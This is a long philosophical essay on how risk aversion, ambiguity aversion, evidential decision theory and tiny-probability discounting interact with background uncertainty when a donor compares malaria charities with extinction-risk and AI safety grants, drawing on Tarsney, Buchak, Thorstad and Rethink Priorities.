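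Both links can hold at once. Our survival could be less important if the universe is crowded and more dangerous if life elsewhere is miserable, so we would have to estimate both effects to know whether caution favors preventing extinction. The link through quality seems the more serious problem for extinction-risk work, because it can make a saved future bad and not just redundant.

The link matters less for work that improves the futures we might get. Suppose one project would raise the value of a saved bad future from −10 to 0, and another would add 6.7 to a saved good one. Each has an expected value of about 4, but the agent in the first example values them at 8 and 4, because the first project's benefit comes in the bad universe. Independent background uncertainty removes most of a cautious agent's extra reason to prevent the worst futures, but a shared cause restores some of it.

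### When one choice is evidence of many others

Humanity's choices, not only its outcomes, may be linked to those of life elsewhere. In *causal decision theory*, an agent judges a choice by what it would bring about, while in *evidential decision theory* she judges it by how things are likely to be given that she makes it. The two theories lead to different choices in Newcomb's Problem, where you can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. An evidentialist takes only the closed box, since people who do so nearly always find the million. A causal decision theorist takes both, since the choice can't change what is already inside.

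Wilkinson (2022) argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* that an evidentialist can hardly be risk-averse in practice when making moral decisions. In a large universe, many agents like her face similar choices, so her choice is evidence about theirs. If good done far away counts as much as good done nearby, she has to compare a world in which many of them play safe with one in which many take the risk. The long-run argument for maximising expected value then applies, with many agents each gambling once instead of one agent gambling many times.

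Wilkinson gives the example of choosing between saving one person from drowning for certain and taking a 1-in-37 chance of saving 38. The square-root donor refuses the gamble when it is offered once but prefers it when 1,000 agents face the same choice, by an average score of about 31.9 to 31.6. Wilkinson says 1,000 repetitions are also enough for Buchak's agent with r(p) = p², but that agent would need about 16,500. The argument still holds, since a large universe could contain many more agents than that.

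For any finite number of agents, though, some attitudes to risk still favour the safe option. Wilkinson's stronger argument therefore relies on an infinite universe. He compares infinite worlds by adding up the value within a region around some point and letting the region grow. If infinitely many agents take independent gambles with the higher expected value, their world is certain to be better than if they all took the safe option, so even an extremely cautious agent would prefer that they all gamble.

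She doesn't need to be sure that the universe is infinite, because on all but rather extreme views, a moderate chance of an infinite gain outweighs a finite loss. It also doesn't matter that some agents tend to do the opposite of what she does, as long as they are in the minority. Wilkinson thinks they probably are, since most agents she knows of resemble her at least weakly.

A donor who doubts evidential decision theory might still be persuaded to act on it. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that agents whose decisions are correlated with an altruist's raise the stakes under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory. If there are enough such agents, an altruist who is unsure between the two theories should generally follow the evidential one. But this argument gives a theory extra weight because more is at stake if it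 is true, and someone already wary of letting large stakes outweigh low probabilities may not accept that.

Wilkinson's argument helps with the donor's worry that a grant for extinction-risk work will almost certainly achieve nothing. Suppose a billion donors in different civilisations each make a grant with an independent one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe. About a thousand grants will succeed, give or take a few dozen. An evidentialist who sees her choice as evidence about what all billion donors will do therefore no longer faces only a remote chance of doing any good.

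But averaging removes only the luck that differs from one civilisation to another. If the same unknown fact makes all the saved futures good or all of them bad, the donors together produce about a thousand good futures or about a thousand bad ones. In the first example, the average value of a saved future is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, however many donors there are, so it never settles near the expected value of +2. Similarly, if alignment is practically impossible everywhere, the number of successful alignment grants won't be close to a thousand.

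For dependent outcomes, Wilkinson appeals to a version of the law of large numbers that requires limited variance, and covariance between outcomes that fades to zero as agents get further apart. He finds this plausible, at least for decisions with limited stakes, because we should learn less and less from the result of a choice here about results further away. That seems right for the weather or a local election, but not for facts about consciousness or the difficulty of alignment, which are the same in a distant galaxy. Decisions about extinction-risk work also have very high stakes, so they fall outside the limited-stakes case.

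Correlated choices also undermine the assumption that the payoff is small compared with the background. Tarsney's definition of independence applies to whichever probabilities the agent uses, causal or evidential. For an evidentialist, the choices of agents like her count as part of what she is choosing rather than part of the background. Suppose one saved future is worth a hundredth of the scale ρ of a Laplace background. Saving it dominates doing nothing if it is about 1.01 times as likely to be good as bad. If she is instead in effect choosing for a thousand such futures, which will all be good or all be bad, the payoff is ten times ρ, and saving them dominates only if they are about 22,000 times as likely to be good as bad.

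An infinite universe doesn't restore the argument. Infinitely many agents save good futures if the shared fact is favourable, and bad ones if it is unfavourable. So neither choice is certain to produce the better world, and whether a 60 per cent chance of saving good futures is worth a 40 per cent chance of saving bad ones again depends on her attitude to risk.

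## Which kinds of caution does the argument leave standing?

A donor can accept Tarsney's theorem and a wide, independent background and still give to the malaria charity, if her caution isn't about how well the whole world goes. But a theorem in *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* shows that, under plausible levels of background risk, no theory of choice can combine aversion to small gambles with respect for stochastic dominance and sensitivity to the background. Donors who value the world's total on a flattening curve, or who follow Buchak's theory, respect dominance and take the background into account, so they lose nearly all their caution about small gambles. A donor who wants to keep that caution has to violate stochastic dominance or ignore the background.

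### Caution about one's own contribution

The obvious way to preserve caution is to leave the background out. A donor with *difference-making risk aversion* is cautious about how much good her own action adds, compared with doing nothing. Let B again be the background and X the good her grant does. The world is worth B if she does nothing and B + X if she makes the grant, so her contribution is X whatever B is. She still faces the same choice between saving 200 lives and taking a long shot, however uncertain she is about distant galaxies.

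She also reacts differently to a grant that could backfire, such as the earlier one with a three-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance of causing one. She can't subtract one chance from the other, because causing a catastrophe and preventing one are opposite results for her. Suppose she applies Pettigrew's mildly cautious rule, r(p) = p^1.5, to her own contribution. The possible harm then scores about −1.5 millionths of the value of the future at stake, and the possible good only +0.005 millionths, so she rejects the grant however good the future would be. At that risk of causing a catastrophe, she would accept only if the chance of preventing one were about 130 times the risk.

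Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that preferences like hers aren't truly benevolent. A purely benevolent person, in their sense, prefers one option to another exactly when it is better. In one of their examples, a fair coin helps decide how good the world will be:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Option A | 20 | 10 |
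| Option B | 10 | 20 + x |

Option A adds 10 however the coin lands, while option B adds nothing on heads and 20 + x on tails, where x is a small positive number. A donor who scores her own contribution by its square root prefers A whenever x is below 20. (Greaves and colleagues put the limit at 2.5, but their figures give 20.) B is as likely as A to produce a world worth at least 10, and as likely to produce one worth at least 20, but only B can produce one worth 20 + x. B therefore dominates A. She also chooses a dominated option whenever she gives to the malaria charity even though a grant's chance of success is above Tarsney's threshold.

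Such preferences can also make a group's combined result worse. In an example from the same paper, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives and does a small amount of harm. The risky one saves four lives or none, and if both choose it, exactly one of their projects will succeed. If the harm is small enough, each prefers the safe project, so together they save four lives and do some harm. If both had chosen the risky project, they would have been certain to save four lives without that harm.

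The problem grows with the number of donors. Suppose ten thousand donors have $1 million each, and each can either make a grant to prevent a catastrophe that will otherwise kill all eight billion people or buy malaria nets that save 200 lives. Exactly one of the grants would work, but nobody knows which, so each has a one-in-10,000 chance. A donor who takes the square root of the lives she herself saves, then multiplies by the probability of saving them, scores the grant at 8.9 and the nets at 14.1, so she buys the nets. If the other donors reason as she does, together they save two million people from malaria, but nobody prevents the catastrophe and it kills everyone.

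Benevolent people can also fail to coordinate because they have different beliefs or can't talk to each other. But the ten thousand donors agree about every probability and would still buy nets after a long discussion. Greaves and colleagues prove that donors who maximise the same expected value and share the same probabilities always have a better stable arrangement available. The ten thousand could escape this problem by being cautious about the difference they make together. But it is hard to see why the group should stop at ten thousand, and if it includes everyone, caution about "our" contribution becomes ordinary caution about the world.

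The best reply is that giving doesn't have to be purely benevolent. Greaves and colleagues leave room for this, since they stop short of calling difference-making preferences immoral. They consider a donor who wants her life to mean something and would feel that a grant with no effect had been a sacrifice for nothing. They answer that if the meaning is supposed to come from benevolence, she can hardly get it by acting against benevolence. That seems right for her, but it doesn't cover a donor who gives out of compassion, or who thinks justice requires her to help people who are dying now. This second donor's reasons don't depend on the total value of the world, so the argument from background uncertainty doesn't apply to them, though she should not describe her choice as the one that does the most good.

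Even she needs some account of what counts as "doing nothing", because under Pettigrew's rule two funders with the same money, evidence and caution can make opposite choices depending on what they did last year. Suppose the grant has a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion lives and can do no harm. A donor whose baseline is doing nothing values it at 8 lives, so she chooses the malaria charity, which would almost certainly save 200. A foundation that already makes such grants every year might instead treat carrying on as its baseline. Switching to malaria nets would almost certainly save 200 people, but it brings a one-in-a-million chance of having let everyone die. The switch scores about −11,800 under the same rule, so the foundation keeps making the grants.

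This kind of caution also explains much of the appeal of splitting donations between charities. If two charities each have an independent 50 per cent chance of achieving nothing, splitting the money lowers the chance of achieving nothing to 25 per cent. In *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, Buchak argues that avoiding risk can be a good reason to split donations. A donor who is cautious only about the world's total value largely loses that reason when background uncertainty is wide and independent of what the charities achieve, though she may still split her money because each charity's returns diminish.

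### When the probabilities are unclear

Tarsney assumes that the donor assigns a precise probability to everything. Many people would say they have no such number for the chance that $1 million prevents a catastrophe. An *ambiguity-averse* person prefers known chances to unknown ones. In the standard test, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour they have to bet on, and no single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains that.

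A common model gives such a person a set of probabilities. She works out an option's expected value under each member of the set, then takes

α × (lowest expected value) + (1 − α) × (highest expected value),

where an α above one half means that she is ambiguity-averse.

Without precise probabilities, the donor can no longer average rival hypotheses, as Tarsney's argument requires. Suppose she thinks a grant's chance of securing a vast future could be 10^-6 or 10^-10, and the interquartile range of a Laplace background could be 10^9 or 10^16 lives. If she gives each possibility equal weight, the grant's overall chance is about 5 × 10^-7. This exceeds the threshold of about 1.4 × 10^-7 that the averaged background sets against the charity's 200 lives, so she must make the grant. If she refuses to average, the grant dominates in three of the four combinations, but with the lower chance and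 the narrower background, its chance falls short of the threshold by a factor of nearly 3,000. She also loses her fallback for fat tails, that an average inherits the fattest tail among its candidates, because it too depends on averaging.

The argument still holds if the grant dominates under every probability in an agent's set. As Greaves and colleagues note, an agent of the α type can then respect dominance, however averse to ambiguity she is. If funders disagree only about whether a grant's chance of success is 10^-6 or 10^-7, both estimates may be above the threshold.

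If the hypotheses disagree about whether the grant helps at all, no background uncertainty will settle whether to make it. Suppose the grant makes a catastrophe three in a million less likely under one hypothesis and one in a million more likely under another. The donor scores it, in millionths, at 3(1 − α) − α, where α is the weight she gives the worst case, so the score is negative when α is above 0.75. Ambiguity about an independent background doesn't change how the options compare, because it lowers the worst case by the same amount for every option and raises the best case by the same amount for every option. A wide background makes her risk-neutral about small gambles but leaves her just as averse to ambiguity.

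Ambiguity aversion doesn't always count against the grant, though. Suppose estimates of the risk run from 1 to 20 per cent, and the grant removes a ten-millionth of whatever the risk is. Its chance of preventing a catastrophe is then between 1 and 20 in a billion. For a donor who cares about the world's total, the worst hypothesis is a 20 per cent risk, which is also where the grant helps most. With α at 0.8, she values the grant as if its chance were 16 in a billion. A donor who cares about her own contribution would value it as if its chance were about 5 in a billion, because her worst case is a 1 per cent risk, where the grant helps least.

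Her kind of ambiguity aversion also leads to joint failures. In an example from Greaves and colleagues, two people bet on opposite colours. A win saves 10 lives if the ball comes from the familiar urn and slightly more if it comes from the unknown one. If both choose the same urn, exactly one of them wins. If both avoid the unknown urn, they save 10 lives, when both choosing it would have been certain to save slightly more.

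The alternative is also less clear than it may seem. Randomised trials constrain estimates of how many children malaria nets save, but they don't measure the effects of saving those children over the following centuries.

### Rethink Priorities' comparison

In her 2023 study *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy worked out how much these attitudes matter when comparing actual causes. The study was part of a series by the research organisation Rethink Priorities on alternatives to expected value. Duffy modelled aversion to the worst states of the world, to making no difference or doing harm, and to ambiguity.

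She used Buchak's theory for the first attitude. For the second, she applied a version of it to the donor's own contribution, and also used *weighted linear utility*, which gives results more weight the worse they are. In a further model, a reduction in risk itself counts as making a difference, even if no catastrophe would have happened, and the most pessimistic estimates of that reduction get extra weight.

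The global health options were malaria nets and a campaign for road safety laws with about a 24 per cent chance of success. The animal welfare options were campaigns to get hens out of cages, equipment to stun shrimp before slaughter, and a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp ponds. Duffy also modelled two extinction-risk projects. The "risky" one has a higher expected value than the "conservative" one, but is less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. She modelled each project both with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

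This table gives some of the results as corrected in November 2023. A score of 3 means 1,000 units of good for every $1,000 donated, and −3 means 1,000 units of harm. Units can differ between columns, so scores are best compared within a column.

| | Expected value | Buchak, world's total | Buchak, own contribution | Weighted linear, own contribution | Expected contribution, high ambiguity aversion |
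|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky extinction-risk project, longer effects | 5.0 | 4.3 | −5.3 | −5.4 | −5.1 |
| Conservative project, longer effects | 4.6 | 3.9 | −3.8 | −3.8 | 4.4 |
| Conservative project, shorter effects | 2.8 | 1.9 | −1.8 | −1.6 | 2.5 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

An uncorrected version of the table gives only whole numbers, but after allowing for rounding, only two scores changed materially. Under weighted linear utility, the conservative project with longer effects fell from −2 to −3.8, and the one with shorter effects fell from 0 to −1.6. The corrections therefore made these two extinction-risk projects look worse to some cautious donors, but did not change the broad pattern.

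A donor who is moderately cautious about the world's total still ranks both extinction-risk projects with longer effects first. If she is moderately cautious about her own contribution instead, she considers them worse than doing nothing. Even a small amount of this second kind of caution rules out the risky projects, and a moderate amount rules out the conservative ones too. A donor who maximises expected value gives up 10 certain lives for a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000. If she demands a 3 per cent chance instead, under Rethink Priorities' model she should avoid every extinction-risk project in the study. The main reason is that the projects could backfire, as it was with the three-to-one grant. Ambiguity aversion rules out the risky project but barely affects the conservative one.

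The study doesn't test Tarsney's argument, because it leaves out background value in his sense. Its model of the world's total has eight possible states, which depend only on whether hens are suffering, whether shrimp are suffering and whether a catastrophe destroys the future. The weighted linear model sets the value of everything else to zero, because Duffy thought it was intractable to estimate. A wide, independent background would move the "Buchak, world's total" column towards expected value, which already ranks the same two projects first. It wouldn't change the columns about the donor's own contribution. Philosophers disagree about whether weighted linear utility should apply to contributions or totals. If it applies to totals, a wide enough background would bring it close to expected value too.

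The scores are less trustworthy than the pattern. Duffy says that many of her inputs are guesses, and her models don't account for diminishing returns. Rethink Priorities has since said that it plans to use several decision theories alongside expected value, because it finds no argument for any single theory decisive.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Some donors think it is reasonable to treat a small enough chance as zero. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, examines ways this rule could work and finds a drawback in each.

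The crudest rule ignores any outcome whose probability is below some limit. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays K dollars, where K is a whole number drawn at random between −1 and some enormous number. Every outcome is improbable enough to ignore, so the rule leaves nothing to evaluate, although the game is clearly worth playing. The rule also violates *statewise dominance*, the principle that an option is better if it is better in some state and worse in none. For example, it ranks a grant that saves 200 lives equally with one that saves the same 200 and has a tiny chance of saving a million more.

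Using tiny chances only to break ties settles that case, but Kosonen shows that the rule still violates statewise dominance in other cases. Another approach is to ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. She examines three forms, and each violates either statewise or stochastic dominance. Some also lead to circular preferences.

The more plausible versions look at the whole range of results. *Tail discounting* ignores the very best and very worst results, up to a fixed probability at each end, and takes the expected value of the rest. It avoids these dominance problems, so background uncertainty should affect it, and the effect is large. Suppose a donor ignores the best and worst one-in-10,000 of possible totals, and her background is a Laplace distribution of scale ρ. A vast prize that comes with a much smaller probability p is then worth about

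p × ρ × ln(5,000), or 8.5 × p × ρ.

If the background's interquartile range is a billion lives, a one-in-a-million chance of a vast future is worth about 6,100 lives to her, compared with 200 for the charity. With no background, she would value that chance at zero, because it is a hundredth of her limit. With the background, trimming removes the extreme totals, but the grant still slightly improves her chance of reaching each total in between.

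So she can go on ignoring the grant only if she trims her own contribution rather than the world's total. Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that discounting small probabilities doesn't defeat longtermism. According to a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, extinction isn't improbable enough to ignore, and neither is the chance that people acting together prevent it. The summary's conservative estimate is that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the risk by at least one in 100,000. Only the individual donor's share is tiny, and a case in Kosonen's thesis shows the danger of looking at shares one at a time. If someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration, each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but there is a high chance that the bullet hits somebody.

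Another objection to tail discounting is that it violates *independence*, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't change which is better. Suppose the donor ignores chances below one in 10,000, and a grant has a 1.5-in-10,000 chance of a vast good. Leaving the background aside, she prefers the grant to the charity. Then suppose a coin toss first decides whether she can give. The grant's overall chance falls to 0.75 in 10,000, which is below her threshold, so she prefers the charity. Before the toss she would pay a small fee to change her plan from grant to charity, and if the coin then let her give, she would pay another fee to change it back. Kosonen calls this a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small chances. A wide background mostly removes this problem, because the donor then values small chances roughly in proportion to their size, but it also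 removes most of the caution that attracted her to the rule.

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, explain why every version has problems. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with a probability 0.1 per cent lower than that, and so on. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in 10^21 of living at all. Someone who ignores chances below one in 10,000 stops after about 9,200 trades, when she refuses to accept a 0.1 per cent lower chance however much extra life she is offered in exchange. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. The alternatives are to accept tiny chances of vast goods, or to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better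 than C.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney argues that a general requirement to refuse long shots conflicts with a minimal dominance principle, the ban on circular preferences, and the idea that any outcome could be made better or worse. He therefore draws a milder lesson, that someone who dislikes fanaticism should say people *may* refuse such gambles, not that they must. His threshold likewise permits refusal without requiring it.

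### Average and egalitarian views

A donor might resist the long shot because of her values, whatever her attitude to risk. According to *average utilitarianism*, a world is better when average welfare is higher. Suppose the eight billion people alive now were the only people who had ever lived. Adding 10^52 future people who were just as happy would leave the average unchanged, but saving 200 people from malaria would raise it.

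Tarsney and Thomas reconsider such views in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024). Suppose N beings exist whom our choice can't affect, with an average welfare of w̄. Adding n beings with welfare w changes the average by

n × (w − w̄) / (N + n).

When N is much larger than n, this is close to n × (w − w̄) / N. Since N is the same for every option, the donor ranks options by n × (w − w̄), the total amount by which the new lives exceed the fixed level w̄. An average utilitarian in a large enough world therefore behaves like someone who adds up value.

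Roughly 10^21 vertebrates have already lived. If their average welfare was zero, a future of 10^17 happy people would raise the average by about 10^-4, and saving 200 lives would raise it by 2 × 10^-19. These gains are proportional to the number of lives involved. With Bostrom's 10^52 lives, our descendants would far outnumber those vertebrates, and the gain would level off at what 10^21 lives would be worth on the additive view. That is still so large that a grant would beat the charity in expectation if its chance of securing that future were above about 2 × 10^-19.

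Something similar happens with egalitarian views. How much one person's gain reduces inequality depends on where she stands relative to everyone else. If nearly everyone else is beyond our reach, we can hardly change the overall distribution of welfare, so a gain at any given level of welfare has a fixed weight, which is greater for people who are worse off. Tarsney and Thomas show that various egalitarian theories therefore converge on *prioritarianism*, an additive view that gives priority to the badly off.

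These results depend on the size of the background, and hold even if the donor is certain of it. They revive the argument from the number of future people, but that argument doesn't always favour humanity's survival. If most beings elsewhere live better lives than our descendants would, w is below w̄, and an average utilitarian should think our survival makes the world worse. Past animals probably keep w̄ low, though flourishing alien civilisations could raise it.

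### Should beings we can't affect matter?

It still seems absurd that a donor should consult a cosmologist before choosing between malaria nets and AI safety. Beings in distant galaxies can't benefit from anything she does or help the people she might help.

Tarsney replies with the story of Methuselah's box. Methuselah can't affect the years in the box, but nobody thinks they are irrelevant to his choice, because they are part of the life he cares about. An impartial donor cares about distant lives in the same way, even though she can't affect them. A donor who finds this unconvincing may be less impartial than she thought.

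Another reason to doubt the objection is that it leads to fanaticism, which most objectors want to avoid. For any sure good and any probability, however small, that probability of a large enough prize dominates the sure good if the background is wide enough. A donor who respects dominance must then prefer the long shot. If distant value should never change her choice, she must also prefer the long shot when there is no background, which makes her fully fanatical. Kosonen's thesis sets out several arguments of this kind. Timid theories avoid fanaticism, but Beckstead and Thomas point out that on those theories, which option is best can depend on events in remote regions of space and time that nobody can change.

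The objection has more force against Buchak's theory in particular. Her agent with r(p) = p² chose saving 200 people for certain over a 50 per cent chance of saving 500, until she became uncertain about the rest of the universe. If an astronomer told her exactly how much value the rest of the universe contains, she would go back to saving the 200 whatever the answer was, because she would no longer be uncertain. Before hearing the answer, she values the gamble at nearly 250 lives, so she would sacrifice almost 50 lives to stop the astronomer from telling her something irrelevant to how many people either option saves. This can't happen to someone who maximises expected utility, because if they would choose the safe option whatever the answer was, they would also choose it before hearing the answer.

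That is a reason to doubt Buchak's theory, or at least to doubt that it combines well with a vast background. It doesn't help an impartial donor who wants to ignore distant value and still refuse long shots. She can do both only by caring about her own contribution, and then she has to accept the resulting dominated choices and joint failures.

| Kind of caution | Does background uncertainty change its verdict? | Reason |
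|---|---|---|
| Flattening utility or Buchak's theory, applied to the world's total | Yes, if the payoff is independent of the background | Small payoffs count at close to their expected value |
| Caution about one's own contribution | No | The background cancels |
| Ambiguity about whether the grant helps or harms | No | The same ambiguity about the background applies to every option |
| Ignoring the extremes of the world's total | Yes | The grant improves the chances of totals in the middle |
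| Ignoring a tiny chance of making a difference oneself | No | The background cancels |
| Average and some egalitarian views | The background's size changes it, without any need for uncertainty | A large unaffected population makes these views nearly additive |

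## Does expected value favour AI and extinction-risk work in the first place?

Wide, independent background uncertainty pushes cautious donors towards whichever option has the higher expected value, but it doesn't affect which option that is. If malaria nets did more good in expectation than AI safety grants, it would push donors towards nets. Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future lives doesn't necessarily give AI safety the higher expected value, because humanity would have to survive AI and then everything else for a very long time to reach a future that size.

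### Tarsney's two models of the far future

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, works out how much those later dangers matter. The estimate that the $1 million grant lowers the risk by 2 × 10^-14 comes from the same paper. He supposes that if everyone spent a thousand years working only on reducing the risk, they would raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of the total, so he estimates that the grant raises the chance by two trillionths of a percentage point.

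From the year 3022, the grant goes on doing good until the first *nullifying event*, after which it no longer matters whether the grant succeeded. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the grant saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate r, the chance of avoiding them for t years is e^(−rt), and the grant's expected value is

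p × ∫ V(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where V(t) is the yearly value of having a civilisation at time t.

In the *steady state* model, people never leave the solar system and V(t) stays at 6 billion healthy life-years per year, Tarsney's estimate of what Earth produces now. He stops counting after 500 million years, when the Sun may make Earth uninhabitable. In the *cubic growth* model, people start settling other stars in 3022, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million people. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, but with a much smaller multiplier once settlers leave the Milky Way.

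The table gives the grant's value as a multiple of the good $1 million would do in public health, which Tarsney puts at 10,000 healthy life-years.

| Yearly chance of a nullifying event | Value if humanity stays on Earth | Value if humanity settles the stars | When 99% of the value has arrived, with settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 | 100,000 years |
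| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 | 1 million years |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million | 5.6 million years |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion | 1 billion years |

The third column changes so fast because the integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴. While settlers are still filling the Milky Way, a tenfold drop in the rate of nullifying events makes the grant 10,000 times more valuable. The break-even rate in this model is about one in 7,400 a year, or 1.3 per cent per century. A civilisation spread over thousands of stars might well be safer than that, but nobody has much evidence either way.

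These results are for a grant with almost no chance of working. If it raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and Earth eventually supported a hundred times as much value as it does now, it would beat the public health grant even if nobody left the solar system and a nullifying event happened about every 170 years. If it raised the chance of survival by one in a million, it would match the public health grant within two years of 3022, at Earth's present level of value.

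Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry object that Tarsney takes for granted that the grant's effects last a thousand years, and only questions whether they persist after that. Their imaginary sceptic points out that experts struggle to forecast events even ten years ahead. The objection is fair, but it weakens the case for the grant less than it might seem. Suppose a grant lowers this century's extinction risk by one in a million, and each of the next nine centuries carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. Humanity has a 13 per cent chance of getting through those nine centuries, so the grant raises the chance that humanity reaches the year 3022 by about one in 7.5 million. The later risks therefore shrink the grant's effect by a factor of about 7.5, which is far smaller than the disagreement about what the grant achieves this century.

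### Does a high risk make prevention less valuable?

Many people who want to reduce existential risk think it is very high. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at an Oxford conference in 2008 gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for extinction. Both figures cover all causes and predate today's AI systems. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that such pessimism weakens the case for prevention.

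His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent every century, the expected value of the future is that of four centuries like this one. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, it is that of nearly a thousand. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk, while leaving later risks unchanged, gains f × v, where v is the value of one century. This gain doesn't depend on the risk per century, r, because a higher risk means there is more to remove but a shorter expected future to save. Even making this century perfectly safe would add only the value of one extra century.

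Assuming that civilisation will grow raises the value of reducing extinction risk by less than one might expect. Suppose the value of a century rises with the square of its distance from now. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and almost 50,000 times if it is 0.2 per cent. Removing a tenth of the risk in *every* century also adds little, being worth only five-ninths of the present century's value if there is no growth and the risk is 20 per cent per century.

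If existential risk is 20 per cent in every century, the chance of surviving a thousand centuries is about 10^-97. Multiplying Bostrom's 10^52 lives by that chance gives an expected number of lives close to zero. In a Global Priorities Institute working paper, Thorstad argues that leading models overstate the value of reducing existential risk by many orders of magnitude because they neglect relevant parameters.

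But Thorstad argues only against the claim that prevention has *astronomical* value, and a donor comparing a grant with malaria nets needs much less than that. In Thorstad's simple model, lowering this century's risk by an absolute amount p is worth p × v/r, where v is the value of a century and r is the risk per century. At Tarsney's 6 billion healthy life-years per year, v is 600 billion. If r is 20 per cent for ever and $1 million lowers the risk by one in a million, the grant is worth 3 million healthy life-years, or 300 times as much as Tarsney's public health grant. If it lowers the risk by only one in ten billion, it is worth 3 per cent as much. The two grants are equal when $1 million lowers the risk by about 3.3 × 10^-9, which is $3 trillion per percentage point. So even if permanent high risk rules out astronomical value, prevention is still the better grant for anyone who thinks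 it costs less than that.

### Could the danger pass?

A longtermist can recover the larger numbers by arguing that we live in a *time of perils*, when risk is high but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. Thorstad considers this the best way to combine high present risk with astronomical value, though he thinks the evidence for it is poor. We can use his formula for such a future to calculate how much the risk would have to fall, and how soon. In each row of this table, the benefit comes from cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent.

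| Length of the dangerous period | Risk per century afterwards | Benefit, in present centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 20% | 0.1 |
| 5 centuries | 1% | 0.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.01% | 3 |
| 5 centuries | 0.01% | 82 |

So the danger has to pass within a few centuries, and the risk remaining after that has to be tiny.

Space settlement is the usual reason to expect extinction risk to fall, since no asteroid can hit every planet at once. But Tarsney notes that it offers little protection against AI, engineered diseases or nuclear war, which are probably the larger risks. He adds that people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined most of the risks that worry us now, so we may keep discovering new ones. Safety research is another possible reason. A commenter on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that Leopold Aschenbrenner's well-known model of falling risk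 depends mainly on the assumption that safety research reduces risk exponentially and quickly. AI may be the greatest danger, but a well-designed system might also help people manage all the others.

This can affect a donor's decision even if she doesn't accept it. Suppose this century's risk is 20 per cent. She is 99 per cent confident that later centuries will be just as dangerous, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that later risk will be 0.01 per cent per century. Averaged over both views, removing a percentage point of this century's risk is worth 1.05 centuries, and 95 per cent of that value comes from the unlikely view. If she were certain that the risk would stay at 20 per cent, the same reduction would be worth 0.05 centuries.

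Tarsney takes this reasoning much further. He thinks everyone should give at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle space and, if they do, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that events that would nullify the grant's effect happen as rarely as once in a million years. Those chances alone make the expected value of his longtermist grant at least 47 times that of the public health grant. If people also give a one-in-a-million chance to each star supporting 10^25 simulated people at a time, and a 1 per cent chance to settlers moving at 80 per cent of the speed of light, the ratio rises to at least 160 billion. One anonymous reviewer thought some of these chances might be as low as 10^-1000, which Tarsney considers overconfident.

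He also has to assume that the other possibilities for settled space aren't bad overall, which Friedman and colleagues find hard to justify. If a donor gives the same one-in-a-million chance to 10^25 miserable people per star, the two possibilities cancel out and she has to compare more ordinary futures instead.

Even if the expected values are right, the background argument supports them much less than one might hope. In the version worth 47 times as much as public health, nearly all the value depends on both the grant working and humanity settling a very safe galaxy. The chance of both is about 2 × 10^-20. By the earlier rule of thumb, the grant could dominate the charity only if the background had an interquartile range of about 1.7 × 10^22 lives, a million times wider than the grant's chance of success alone would require. Under Tarsney's theory, a donor may refuse this sort of gamble.

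### Does only extinction have lasting effects?

*Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* raises a doubt about which outcomes become more likely when people make extinction before 2050 less likely. One possibility is a world where the last human dies slightly later. The author compares this with a pen that vanishes from your desk while you are out of the room for ten minutes. It is probably still in the house, although at the speed of light it could have travelled 180 million kilometres.

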